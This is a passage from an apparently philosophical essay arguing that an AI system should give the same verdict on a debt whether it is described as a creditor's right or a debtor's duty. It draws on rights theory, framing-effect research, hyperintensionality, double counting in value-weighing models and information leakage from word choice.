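2. If the hiker ought to break in, he is not obligated to the owner to stay out.
3. So the owner has a right without the hiker having the corresponding obligation.

The second premise depends on a link between obligation and accountability. Suppose the hiker reaches the owner by walkie-talkie and she tells him to stay off her property. De Kenessey thinks she has no standing to demand that, or to blame him afterwards, because he has sufficient reason to go in. In another of his cases, an assassin is hunting you, and I can find you first only by reading your private diary. He thinks reading it would violate your right to privacy, but that I am obligated to you to read it. If I refused and you survived, you could justifiably blame me.

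This is the most serious challenge so far to giving both wordings the same verdict. Suppose Mary's sister will lose her home tonight unless Mary gives her the £100, and that this justifies paying John late. On de Kenessey's usage, "John has a right that Mary pay him today" is still true, but "Mary is obligated to John to pay him today" is false. If both understood their instructions correctly, a system told that John has the right could allow the delay, while a system told that Mary has the obligation would have to rule it out.

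I think the best reply is to deny that a directed duty has to be a final verdict.

In the formula for correlativity, other considerations can outweigh a duty just as they can outweigh a right, so Mary may still owe John the money today while being justified in paying late. De Kenessey argues that the cabin owner's right survives by pointing out that the hiker should use a public shelter if one is nearby, and that the owner can ask for compensation. This evidence also seems to support the view that the duty survives, since an outweighed duty to keep out of the cabin would explain both facts as well as an outweighed right does.

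De Kenessey says he doesn't mind which labels people use for his distinction, so part of the disagreement is verbal. But the distinction still matters when comparing a system's answers. If the system takes "right" to mean one consideration among others and "duty" to mean the final result, the two sentences differ in meaning, even if they describe the same parties and act in the same detail. We can remove the difference by adding to both sentences that a serious enough need could outweigh the obligation.

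### A society without rights

To find out what rights contribute, Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, where people are very kind but have no rights against one another. He then added duties, such as a motorist's duty to stop at a red light. If two drivers collide there, neither has a grievance against the other. He even allowed loans, promises and marriages, on the condition that people owe the resulting obligations to God or a sovereign, never to each other.

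Feinberg compares this with a stage in childhood. A boy who has kicked his brother may be happy to apologise to their father but resent having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean recognising his brother as somebody he can wrong.

Mary could borrow £100 in Nowheresville and have a duty to hand it to John today. Paying late might well be judged the same way there as in our world. But John couldn't give her until next week, since only the sovereign could release her from the duty. If she never paid, John would be worse off but would have no complaint of his own.

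Feinberg thinks these people lack the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone speaking for him, can claim the money. Feinberg connects this ability with self-respect and being able to look others in the eye.

The example makes a good case that plain duties leave something out. It doesn't show that a right adds anything to a directed duty because, as Attie-Picker (2023) notes in *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, people in Feinberg's world without rights also have no obligations to each other. To separate the two, we would need a society whose members owe each other duties but cannot demand anything, complain, or release anyone from a duty. Whether such a society is possible depends on what "owed to" means.

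### What "owed to" contains

Margaret Gilbert's 2018 book *Rights and Demands* is about how one person comes to have the standing, or authority, to demand an act of another. An armed robber can demand your money but has no authority to do so, to use an example from Gopal Sreenivasan's 2019 review, *Rights and Demands*.

In *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*, Kamm (2021) raised concerns about the book's account of the connection between directed duties and the standing to demand something. As Gilbert reports it, Kamm holds that if you have a right, someone else has a duty owed to you in particular, and she suggests that Gilbert denies this. The two agree that, on Kamm's account of rights, someone can have a right without the standing to demand what they have a right to.

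Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, a reply to Kamm, says the answer depends on what "directed duty" means. Most theorists start with a plain duty, such as Mary's duty to pay, and add some relation to John. For example, the payment may serve his interests, he may be able to waive or enforce the duty, or the duty may be a response to his moral status. Gilbert calls this the "duty-plus" assumption and thinks it may well be wrong. In her usage, Mary's duty to John is equivalent to John's standing to demand that she pay, and we needn't assume that it contains a plain duty.

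If Gilbert is right, "owes John" already includes John's standing to demand, so saying that John has a right adds nothing. The duty-plus view leads to much the same conclusion, because whatever makes the duty directed also makes John the right-holder. In Bowen's simple version of the will theory, Ann owes Ben a duty to meet him if, only if and because he can waive it, and the same power gives him the right. In a "demand theory", the standing to demand plays both roles instead.

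The same is true of the interest theory, although under that theory someone other than the right-holder can have the powers to waive and enforce the duty. According to Kramer, will theorists want the right-holder to have those powers at every stage. Before any violation, the holder can keep the duty in place or end it. After a violation, they can pursue enforcement or drop it, and after a judgment, they can insist on the remedy or give it up.

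The two theories give different answers if John is a small child who has inherited the loan. On the will theory, he can't hold the right because he isn't competent to make these choices, so Mary doesn't owe the duty to him, though she may owe it to his guardian. On the interest theory, he has the right and she owes him the duty. On both theories, the child has the right if and only if Mary owes him the duty.

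Sreenivasan doubts that anyone with the standing to demand that a duty be done must be the person to whom it is owed. He recalls his mother's stories of strangers in a German park who told her how to bring up her sons. They evidently thought they could demand that she do her duty as a mother, but presumably not that she owed it to them. Similarly, in Locke's state of nature everyone may enforce everyone else's duties, so a passer-by could demand that Mary repay John, though she would owe the passer-by nothing. This seems a good objection to treating being owed a duty as equivalent to having the standing to demand it, unless there is a special kind of demand that only John can make. Feinberg's distinction between claiming the money and claiming that it belongs to Jones suggests that there might be.

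Attie-Picker makes the opposite objection, that we can owe things to people who have no standing to demand them. In one of his cases, a couple divide up the cooking and Tuesday is the wife's turn. She is a doctor, and she calls from the hospital during an emergency to ask whether her husband could make dinner. She can ask, but "Cook me some dinner!" would be out of place. Still, if he refuses simply because it is her day, she can reasonably resent it and expect an apology. Attie-Picker suggests that the husband is obligated to her even though she isn't entitled to the meal. If he does cook, she would be grateful in a way she wouldn't be on Monday, when it was his turn, which also suggests that she isn't entitled to it.

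One could reply that she has a right to have her emergency taken seriously, though not a right to dinner. That explains her resentment but explains her gratitude less well, because taking the emergency seriously seems to mean making the dinner. Perhaps it is better to accept that some rights let their holder complain but not demand, which would preserve correlativity but weaken the idea of a right. John's position is simpler because he can demand his money, complain if he isn't paid, and waive the debt.

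### Wronging someone without violating a right

Complaint also connects rights with wronging. Cruft (2022) writes that violating a duty owed to another party wrongs that party. Cornell's cases cast doubt on the further idea that every such wrong violates a right of the person wronged.

In Lottery, one of several cases Jonker sets out, a donor plans to give most of his fortune to one person drawn at random from a list of thousands. The man hired to run the event disappears with the money, and then your name is drawn. Cornell thinks the thief has wronged you, though at the time of the theft you had no better claim to the prize than anyone else on the list. He worries that if we infer a right from every wrong of this sort, we will end up with so many rights that they no longer settle who controls an act or help the person deciding what to do.

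Jonker replies that the right belonged to whoever would win. This reply works well because only one person fits that description and the thief knew that somebody would win.

In a harder case, Fireworks, you set up a display and forget the warning signal, and two children wander up to it. You can probably save only one. The girl has no family, while the boy has parents who would be heartbroken if he died. Cornell judges that the children have equal rights to rescue, but that if the boy dies you also wrong his parents. If the parents had a right that you save him, more rights would favor saving him, and you would have to choose him over the girl.

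Jonker answers that the parents do have a right, but that it ranks below the children's rights and shouldn't break the tie. This is not entirely convincing, because we would expect a lower-ranking consideration to count when the higher-ranking ones are tied. His appeal to equality is stronger. It would be unfair to treat the girl worse because of an accident of her history, so we should give the same weight to whoever might love either child, even if it turns out that nobody loves her.

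Johann Frick's case, which Jonker takes from an unpublished paper, concerns justified harm. Suppose saving some number of people would make it permissible to kill one man, and a runaway trolley will kill one more than that number unless you push him in front of it. Frick thinks you may push him, but that you still wrong him. The case is therefore an example of wronging someone without acting impermissibly, but not of wronging someone who had no right against what you did, because Frick's definition of wronging requires such a right.

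De Kenessey takes the opposite view of justified harm. He thinks the hiker violates the owner's right without wronging her. So if the threatened eviction justifies Mary in paying late, the two might disagree about whether she wrongs John. Jonker accommodates Frick's case by saying that wronging requires infringing a right inappropriately "in some sense". That protects his thesis but makes it hard to test, given that pushing the man was permissible.

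None of these disputes separates a claim-right from the directed duty that matches it. If you had no right against the thief before the draw, he had no matching duty to you then either. A system may need to take a side before it tells John whether Mary has wronged him, but it would need to do so whether the question is about his right or her duty.

### Which position the requirement needs

Identity would support the same-answer requirement most directly. If the right and the duty are a single relation between John and Mary, describing it in different words doesn't change the relation or its strength. But the requirement doesn't depend on identity, which many philosophers reject.

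Even if the right and the duty are two facts that always go together, the answer should be the same, provided that the same considerations can outweigh both. The loan then gives rise to both, whichever one the speaker mentions, and a verdict on paying late has to take account of the whole situation. The formula doesn't tell us how much the right or the duty weighs, but if the facts of the loan stay fixed, the case for paying John is equally strong in both versions of the story.

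Someone who thinks that rights explain duties can accept all this. Raz could agree that the two sentences should get the same verdict and still object to the answer that John has a right because Mary has a duty. His view conflicts with the requirement only if the right can remain after the duty has gone. On de Kenessey's usage it can, so a system could consistently answer that John has a right to the money today but that Mary is not obligated to him to pay it today.

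## The argument for giving one answer

The argument for the same-answer requirement works whether a right and its duty are one fact or two that always go together. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both members of a matched pair are true in exactly the same circumstances.
2. A verdict should depend only on the circumstances it is about.
3. Swapping one member for the other changes nothing else that bears on the verdict.
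4. So a system should give both members the same verdict.

Premise 1 applies correlativity to matched pairs of sentences, and it holds even when both sentences in a pair are false. Anyone who uses "duty" for the final result of weighing everything, as de Kenessey uses "obligated", should reject this premise, and with it the argument.

In premise 2, "circumstances" has to cover a range of situations, since no story includes every detail. The debt story leaves open how Mary came to borrow the money and what John does for a living. Let W_R be the set of possible situations that fit the story told with "John has a right", and W_D the set that fit the story told with "Mary owes John a duty". Premise 1 implies that W_R = W_D. If the verdict v depends only on which situations fit the story, then v(W_R) = v(W_D).

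The wording could still matter if it made some of those situations more likely than others. Premise 3 rules this out, but it is the easiest premise to doubt, because speakers sometimes reveal something about a case by their choice of words.

The argument about verdicts also supports treating the obligation as equally strong under both descriptions. Imagine ten versions of the story in which the sister's need grows, from a new pair of shoes in version 1 to a life-saving operation in version 10. Suppose a system lets her need outweigh Mary's duty from version 6 onwards, but lets it outweigh John's right only from version 8. Its verdicts then conflict in versions 6 and 7, and the three premises rule out the conflict in each. For the verdicts to agree in every version, her need must begin to outweigh the duty and the right in the same version. Correlativity alone doesn't fix how strong Mary's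 obligation is, but together with the other premises it means that the strength can't depend on whether the obligation is described as a right or a duty.

### Choices and descriptions

Decision theorists accept something close to premise 2 for choices. The best-known evidence that people violate it comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

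| Programme | Wording about lives saved | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people live (72% chose it) | 400 people die (22% chose it) |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do (28% chose it) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78% chose it) |

Each row describes one programme twice, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure option, so a person could reasonably choose either. But nobody can easily defend preferring the sure option when the outcomes are given as survivors and the gamble when they are given as deaths. Each student saw only one wording, so no student contradicted themselves. If the two groups were alike, though, at least 72 − 22 = 50% of the students would have chosen the sure option under the survivors wording and the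 gamble under the deaths wording.

Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains. One may look taller from where you stand, but which one is taller doesn't depend on your vantage point.

In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "invariance" to the principle that people's preference between two options should stay the same when only the description changes. They list it with three other principles behind the standard theory of rational choice, and report that every theorist accepts it, though many reject at least one of the others. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from violating it. Describing the results of two lung cancer treatments by survival rates rather than death rates influenced experienced physicians no less than patients.

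Violations can also be costly. In one of their problems, people made two choices side by side:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750 and so is better by $10 whatever happens. When the researchers added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to another group, everyone in that group picked the better one.

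Invariance is a principle about preferences, and the verdict that Mary may not delay isn't a preference, but extending the principle to such verdicts seems a small step. Moral philosophers widely accept that two acts can't differ in being right or wrong unless they also differ in some other way. Describing the debt as a right in one report and as a duty in another doesn't create such a difference between two acts of paying late. If what Mary ought to do depends partly on how she sees her situation, then her view is one of the facts and belongs in both versions of the story.

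In the 1986 paper, two descriptions count as the same problem only if the decision-maker would regard them as the same on reflection. De Kenessey wouldn't regard the two sentences about the debt that way, so invariance alone gives him no reason to treat them alike. That defense isn't available to a system that accepts correlativity when asked about it directly and then gives conflicting verdicts on the debt.

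Tversky and Kahneman also suggest converting every description into one standard form before evaluating it. They point out that people already do this with grammar, since listeners soon forget whether a sentence was active or passive and remember only what it meant. "Mary owes John £100" and "John is owed £100 by Mary" differ only in this way, and describing the debt as John's right or as Mary's duty changes the wording only a little more. The standard form for the debt could be a short record of who owes what to whom, by when, and what might outweigh the obligation. A system that reached its verdict from this record could not react to the word "right" or "duty".

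### When equivalent descriptions are not interchangeable

Philosophers have found many contexts in which the choice between two equivalent descriptions matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents, meaning contents that are true in all the same possible situations. Belief is one such concept, since people are readier to expect success after hearing "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" than after hearing the equivalent "You have a 60% chance of failing". Explanation is another. The set whose members are Socrates and Plato exists because the two men do, but it sounds wrong to say that the men exist because the set does, even though the set and the pair of men exist in exactly the same situations.

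By premise 1, the members of a matched pair are equivalent in this sense, so swapping one for the other in a hyperintensional context could change whether a sentence is true. On Raz's view, "because" creates such a context, since the right explains the duty and not the other way round.

If hyperintensionality were limited to belief and explanation, the argument about verdicts would be safe. But some philosophers think that "ought" and "may" are hyperintensional too. The encyclopedia entry suggests that you may have an obligation to call your sister without having an obligation to call your sister and be identical to yourself, although you couldn't do one without the other. Fine (2026), in *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with Timothy Williamson, gives a less artificial example about permission:

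1. Kit Fine tells a boy called Johnny, "You may have ice cream."
2. In classical logic, having ice cream is equivalent to having ice cream or having ice cream and chocolate.
3. If someone may do X or Y, he may do whichever he likes.
4. So Johnny concludes that he may have ice cream and chocolate.

Johnny could replace "chocolate" with anything else he wanted. Fine avoids this conclusion by denying that the two descriptions of the snack mean the same thing. The shorter description, having ice cream, can be true in only one way, while the longer one can be true in two ways, one of which includes chocolate.

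Federico Faroldi defends the general claim in *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional* (2019). Deontic modals are words such as "ought" and "may". He argues that the opposite view leads to falsehoods and that his own dissolves several old puzzles about obligation and permission. *A Hyperintensional Logical Framework for Deontic Reasons* (2017), an earlier paper he co-wrote, makes the same claim about reasons for action. Other logicians disagree, including Svoboda, who finds Faroldi's arguments about "ought" and "may" unconvincing.

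The same-answer requirement is probably defensible even if Faroldi is right. In the examples about the sister and the ice cream, the rewording changes how the verdict describes the act that someone ought to do or may do. In a matched pair, the description of the act stays the same. Only a sentence in the story changes, and the question is still whether Mary may pay next week. The verdict "Mary may pay next week" contains neither "right" nor "duty", so the rewording doesn't alter it. If both versions of the story describe the same situation, the truth of that verdict can't depend on which word the story uses.

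The reply depends on asking the same question under both descriptions. "May Mary disregard John's right?" and "May Mary neglect her duty to John?" make the descriptions part of what is being judged, and a hyperintensional "may" could in principle treat them differently. "Neglect" also sounds more accusatory than "disregard". A tester does better to ask about the payment itself.

Whether an explanation works can depend on whether it describes the obligation as a right or as a duty, because that description is part of the explanation. "Mary must pay today because John has a right to it" sounds informative, while "Mary must pay today because she owes John a duty to pay today" sounds like repetition. A system can give the first explanation and avoid the second without being inconsistent about the debt.

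Williamson would doubt that even this contrast shows anything about rights and duties. He points out that "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" seems true and "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" seems false, even though "furze" and "gorse" are two words for one plant. He thinks people judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a helpful answer to "Why A?", and helpfulness depends on wording and on what the listener already knows. Fine replies that a pair of words can have a relation in meaning that neither word has alone, so the two sentences about furze may differ after all. Their dispute is over what goes after "because", and both could agree that Mary has to pay.

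### Bermúdez's defence of framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenges premise 2 more directly. In *Against extensionality* (2022), he rejects extensionality (another name for invariance), the principle that the framing of an outcome should never affect preferences, values and decisions. He thinks a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same outcome.

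His main examples come from tragedy. In Aeschylus's play, the Greek fleet can't sail for Troy because the goddess Artemis has stilled the wind, and a prophet tells King Agamemnon that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. As Bermúdez describes him, Agamemnon has two preferences:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

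Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will is murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls preferences like his quasi-cyclical. Someone who has them ranks F1(o) above an alternative A, and A above F2(o), where F1 and F2 are two ways of framing the same outcome o. Bermúdez agrees that truly cyclical preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, are probably irrational, because whatever the person picks, they prefer something else. He denies that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical, because he thinks people's preferences are always about outcomes as framed in some way. He adds that reasons are relative to frames. A description makes some reasons vivid and hides others, so someone trying to do justice to a complicated situation should look at it in more than one way, and may end up with conflicting preferences.

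Someone could similarly defend a system that answers John and Mary differently. Talking about John's right emphasises his entitlement, while talking about Mary's duty draws attention to what paying would cost her. Perhaps the system's answers differ just because the debt is complicated.

Bermúdez's own account gives at least two reasons to resist this. He doesn't defend the framing effects that psychologists find in the laboratory. He notes that people in those experiments usually miss that the two descriptions are equivalent, tend to back down when someone points it out, and show a smaller effect when they see both wordings together. The framing effects he considers rational require knowing that the outcome is the same. A system that answers John in one conversation and Mary in another, seeing only one wording each time, looks much more like the students who read about the disease than like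 Agamemnon.

Agamemnon's two descriptions also contain different information. "Following Artemis's will" leaves out that the victim is his daughter, and "murdering his daughter" leaves out that a goddess demands it, so each omits a relevant reason. The two descriptions in a matched pair give the same details, so neither should add a reason that the other lacks. If mentioning John's right reminds a system of his interests, the system should have considered them anyway.

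Agamemnon may have good reason to feel pulled both ways, but he still has to decide whether to kill Iphigenia, and it wouldn't help him to hear that he is permitted to do it under one description but not under the other. In this example, Bermúdez's defence covers attitudes and the search for reasons, but not the verdict.

He does think framing can rationally change what people choose, and his examples of self-control support him. Someone who prefers another drink tonight to a clear head tomorrow may also prefer "having resisted temptation" to the drink. Both describe the same outcome, but thinking of it as having resisted temptation can get her to put the glass down. In an experiment he cites, children waited about 13 minutes for a larger treat when researchers told them to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, but only about 5 minutes when they thought of them as yummy and chewy.

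These are good examples of framing that helps people do what they already think best. If Mary knows she should pay but keeps putting it off, it may help her to think of the £100 as John's money. A system could reasonably word its encouragement that way, but whether she should pay is a different question. Bermúdez shows that invariance is too strong a rule to apply to every preference, but his examples give little reason for a system to change its verdict between the two versions in a matched pair.

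### One adviser and two parties

There are also practical reasons to want one verdict, and these don't depend on settling whether "ought" is hyperintensional.

One reason to give one answer is fairness to both parties. If a system gives John and Mary opposite verdicts about the debt, they can't both be right, although each can quote the same adviser. Their solicitors could take opposite sides without fault, because each speaks for a client. But a single solicitor who privately told each of them that the other was in the wrong would be cheating at least one of them. A system can still draft John's letter insisting on payment and Mary's letter asking for more time, since neither letter is a verdict. It can also reach different verdicts if John and Mary tell it different facts, but the result shouldn't depend on which of them said "right".

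Another reason is that users could exploit the difference. Suppose a system is stricter about John's right than about Mary's duty. Mary asks whether she may delay in spite of John's right and gets a "no", so she asks again about her duty and gets a "yes". A system may also vary its answer at random when someone repeats the identical question, but then Mary has to keep asking until she gets lucky. If the difference is systematic, she only has to learn once which word works, and she can tell her friends. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the general risk. Reframing a problem while keeping its facts changed models' decisions 28.6% of the time on average, although the paper's rewordings went well beyond swapping one moral term for another.

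People often reword a question for innocent reasons. Mary may ask again because she forgot to mention the eviction, and the system should then be free to change its answer. The requirement only prevents people from getting a more favorable answer by switching between "right" and "duty".

### Counting one obligation twice

The other practical argument concerns systems that weigh considerations against each other. Suppose a system lists everything that bears on whether Mary may delay, gives each item a weight and adds up the two sides. Say the obligation to pay John today has a weight of 3 and the sister's need has a weight of 4. The need wins, so Mary may delay. Now suppose the list has separate headings for rights and duties:

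| Consideration | Against delay | For delay |
|---|---|---|
| John's right that Mary pay him today | 3 | |
| Mary's duty to John to pay him today | 3 | |
| The sister's need | | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Mary must now pay today, but only because the same debt is counted twice. With these weights, counting it under separate headings reverses the verdict whenever the sister's need lies between 3 and 6. Outside that range the verdict stays the same, but the case for paying looks twice as strong as it is.

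Even if the right and the duty are two facts, counting both would be a mistake. The £100 appears in John's accounts as money due to him and in Mary's as money she owes, but she has to pay only £100. The mistake would be worse on Raz's view, where John's interest justifies his right and his right justifies Mary's duty, because adding all three would count one consideration three times.

Sometimes there are two obligations. If Mary has also promised her mother that she will pay John today, she owes it to both John and her mother to pay him today, and would wrong both by delaying.

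Double counting skews the result when some considerations are counted twice and others are not. If all of them were counted twice, the result would not change, since 6 against 8 comes out the same as 3 against 4. A debt can easily be listed as both a right and a duty, but the sister's need may be listed as neither, because she probably has no right to Mary's help. A system that lists rights and duties separately could therefore unintentionally favour people with claims over people with needs.

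An early research system shows how such a list can arise. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could display the different considerations bearing on an act instead of averaging them into one opinion. They had GPT-4 produce about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations, and used these to train a much smaller model called Kaleido. Given a situation, the full system generates 100 items, keeps the relevant ones, removes near-duplicates, and marks each remaining item as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly either.

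The step that removes near-duplicates compares values only with values, rights only with rights and duties only with duties, so it never removes a right for repeating a duty. For "stealing candy from a baby", the system listed the baby's right to have its property respected and a duty to respect others' property, both opposing the theft. It also listed respect for others' property as a value. The right and the duty don't match exactly, because the duty covers everyone's property and doesn't specify that the thief owes it to the baby. But in this case, all three items seem to be about the baby's claim to its candy.

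In its main use the system adds nothing up, and a repetitive list does little harm there. It may even be helpful, because the right identifies who could complain and the duty identifies what the thief has to do. But Sorensen and colleagues also describe an optional version that makes decisions. It scores an act a as

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where the sum runs over every value, right and duty v on the list, R(v|a) is how relevant v is to the act, and V(v|a) is how far v supports or opposes it. So this version does add the items up, and the formula has no term for overlap between them. In the candy case the repetition couldn't have reversed the result, because every item on the list opposed the theft. With considerations on both sides, as in Mary's case, it could.

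Users can set the weight of any item to zero, which would solve the problem if they noticed it. It would be better to check for duplicates across the headings as well as within them, and to weigh each obligation only once. Today's chatbots don't usually compute a sum like this, but one could make a similar mistake if it answered Mary with a list of points for and against, gave John's right and her duty separate bullet points, and then judged by the length of the list.

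### Consistent and wrong

A system could meet the same-answer requirement and still give terrible advice. If it told everybody that debts never matter, it would reach the same verdict on John's right and Mary's duty every time. Similarly, in the disease problem, invariance rules out switching between the programmes when the wording changes, but someone who always takes the gamble satisfies it as well as someone who never does.

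Suppose each question has one correct answer, yes or no. When a system gives conflicting verdicts on a matched pair, exactly one of them is wrong. A system that contradicts itself on 20 pairs out of 100 must therefore have given at least 20 wrong verdicts out of 200, an error rate of at least 10%. Consistency is only weak evidence of correctness, because a system that never contradicts itself might have given no wrong verdicts or 200.

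Researchers often measure whether a model's moral judgments are consistent separately from whether they are correct. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or crowdworkers, and 28 assessed whether judgments stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds even if it didn't match a particular reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on reference standards, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and there may be no single correct answer. They would rather assess reasonableness and consistency together.

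Reasonable people might disagree about whether Mary may delay to prevent an eviction, in which case neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly an error. A system that says "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other still has a problem, because it gave a definite answer both times. If it is unsure, it should say so under both wordings.

When two verdicts conflict, the conflict doesn't show which one to drop. If a system lets an eviction outweigh Mary's duty but lets only a threat to life outweigh John's right, there is no reason to think the correct threshold lies halfway between. Training the system to give the same verdict in both cases could even make it worse, if it settled on the wrong one.

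The only way to choose between the two answers is to look at the reasons for them. Suppose the system said Mary may not pay late when the obligation was described as a right, because "nothing can outweigh a right". When it was described as a duty, the system said she may, because the sister would lose her home tonight and John could easily wait. The first reason is false, as the example of the starving man and the pie shows. The second is at least relevant to whether Mary may pay late, so the system should give up the refusal unless it can find a better reason for it.

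## When the choice of words tells the listener something

The argument for a single answer assumes that replacing "John has a right" with "Mary owes John a duty" changes nothing else that bears on the verdict. A philosopher can stipulate this, but people describing a real debt often choose their wording for a reason, and a listener can learn something from the choice. If people tend to say "right" when a debt is legally enforceable, the word is some evidence that this debt is enforceable. A system that answers the two sentences differently might be drawing the same inference a sensible person would.

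This is the most serious objection to the same-answer requirement, because it accepts correlativity and still concludes that the answers may differ.

### The half-empty cup

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this "information leakage". The standard example is a cup with water up to the halfway mark, which is both half full and half empty. In 2003, McKenzie and a colleague, Nelson, found that people were more likely to call the cup half empty if it had started out full. So someone who hears that the cup is half empty can guess that it used to be full, although the speaker never mentioned it.

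Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that psychologists had worked with an incomplete idea of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they are true in the same circumstances. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Reacting differently to two descriptions is a clear mistake only if they are equivalent in both ways.

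Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* applies this idea to an experiment in which people gave more money to a research team when they read about its success rate than its failure rate. Speakers are more likely to mention successes when a team is generally impressive, so readers who see a success rate have some reason to think well of the team. The entry leaves open whether the same explanation works for choices between risky options, such as the disease problem.

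How much a word reveals depends on how differently speakers use it. Let F be some fact, such as the debt's being enforceable. By Bayes' rule,

P(F | "right") / P(not F | "right") = [P("right" | F) / P("right" | not F)] × [P(F) / P(not F)].

A listener who hears "right" takes the odds they started with that F is true and multiplies them by how often speakers say "right" when F is true, divided by how often they say it when F is false. If that ratio is 1, the listener learns nothing about F from the word. The two sentences about the debt can therefore be true in exactly the same situations, and hearing one rather than the other can still change how likely the listener should consider each situation.

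In one study from *Rights and Responsibilities Are Substitutable Framings That Differentially Affect Judgment* (Vishkin and Ginges, 2021), 581 Americans read about a supplier and a distributor drawing up a contract with a three-week deadline. Some read that both firms needed flexibility, and others that only one did. They then said whether it would be fairer to write the clause as a right or as a responsibility, or whether both were equally fair. When only one firm needed flexibility, 12.2% preferred the right and 44.4% saw no difference. When both firms did, 7.0% preferred the right and 28.0% saw no difference.

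Suppose people who draft contracts followed these preferences and tossed a coin when they saw no difference. They would write a right into 12.2 + 22.2 = 34.4% of the one-sided contracts and 7 + 14 = 21% of the others, a ratio of about 1.6. A reader who started at even odds should then put the chance that the contract was one-sided at about 62% after seeing a right and about 45% after seeing a responsibility. The wording would therefore give the reader a little information about the contract. However, the study asked people what was fair, which may differ from what they would write.

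A language model learns from text in which people have often made such choices, so it may well have picked up these regularities. It also matters who is speaking. Leong (2018) found that in a competitive setting, speakers stopped choosing their words according to the background facts, and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from different wordings. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with a total of 1,211 people, in which framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker and the listener were competing instead of collaborating.

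John probably wants the system he consults on his side, even though he isn't competing with it, so he might write "I have a right to that money" whether or not a court would agree. The system should therefore give his choice of word less weight than a bystander's.

### What "right" and "duty" can suggest

"Right" often suggests that a claim is enforceable. A tenant who says "I have a right to my deposit" sounds ready to go to court, even if the deposit was an informal arrangement with a friend. According to Jonker, this association is why it sounds odd to say that a friend has a right to be listened to. A listener who hears about John's right may likewise assume that he and Mary signed something.

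Calling an obligation a "right" may also remind the listener that the holder can waive it. "Ben has a right to a lift from Ann on Friday" makes it natural to ask whether Ben still wants one, while "Ann owes Ben a duty to drive him on Friday" sounds more as if she must turn up regardless. The two sentences differ only in emphasis, because if Ben can waive the right, he can release Ann from the duty.

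Calling something a right can also suggest that it outweighs other considerations, as in Dworkin's comparison of rights with trumps. The legal scholar Robert Cover, quoted in Broyde and Weiner's *Understanding Rights in Context* (2019), wrote that Americans who take rights seriously understand them as "trumps in the legal game". A hospital manager who hears that a patient has a right to see her notes today may drop other work to find them. A manager who hears that the staff have a duty to show her the notes today may treat finding them as one more task on a long list. Vishkin and Ginges suggest, but have not tested, that a contract dispute may be harder to settle when each side has been assigned rights rather than responsibilities.

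The wording can also suggest how much detail a speaker has in mind. "Workers have a right to safety" sounds like a principle that leaves the details to someone else, whereas "the employer owes workers a duty to fit a guard to every saw" sounds like an instruction.

Finally, duties may seem to vary with the bearer's means. For example, Vishkin and Ginges write that people may think a rich person has a greater duty than a poor one to help someone in need. They also quote the *Universal Islamic Declaration of Human Rights* (1981), which makes people's obligations proportionate to their capacity. Someone who hears that Mary has a duty to pay John may wonder whether she can afford it, a question that may not occur to someone who hears that John has a right to be paid.

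These suggestions conflict. If rights are trumps, Mary has less room to delay when the story mentions John's right, but if rights are broad and leave the details open, she may have more. One can therefore explain almost any difference between a system's two answers after the fact by picking whichever suggestion fits. Such an explanation deserves weight only if the suggested fact was plausible and would have affected the verdict. Enforceability, for example, seems to have little bearing on whether Mary may morally delay, since she would still owe John the money if he had lost the paperwork.

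Restating John's right as Mary's duty also makes Mary the grammatical subject instead of John, and word order can tell the listener something too. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. The researchers then asked who was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had most influenced the answer. Among participants who didn't name the comparisons as the main influence, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did, the gap was smaller, at 51% and 29%.

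Readers who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely overall to accept the implication. But Holmes and colleagues conclude that people don't always accept what they infer, especially when it is a stereotype they have reason to reject. An AI system could similarly notice what "right" suggests about the debt without treating it as fact.

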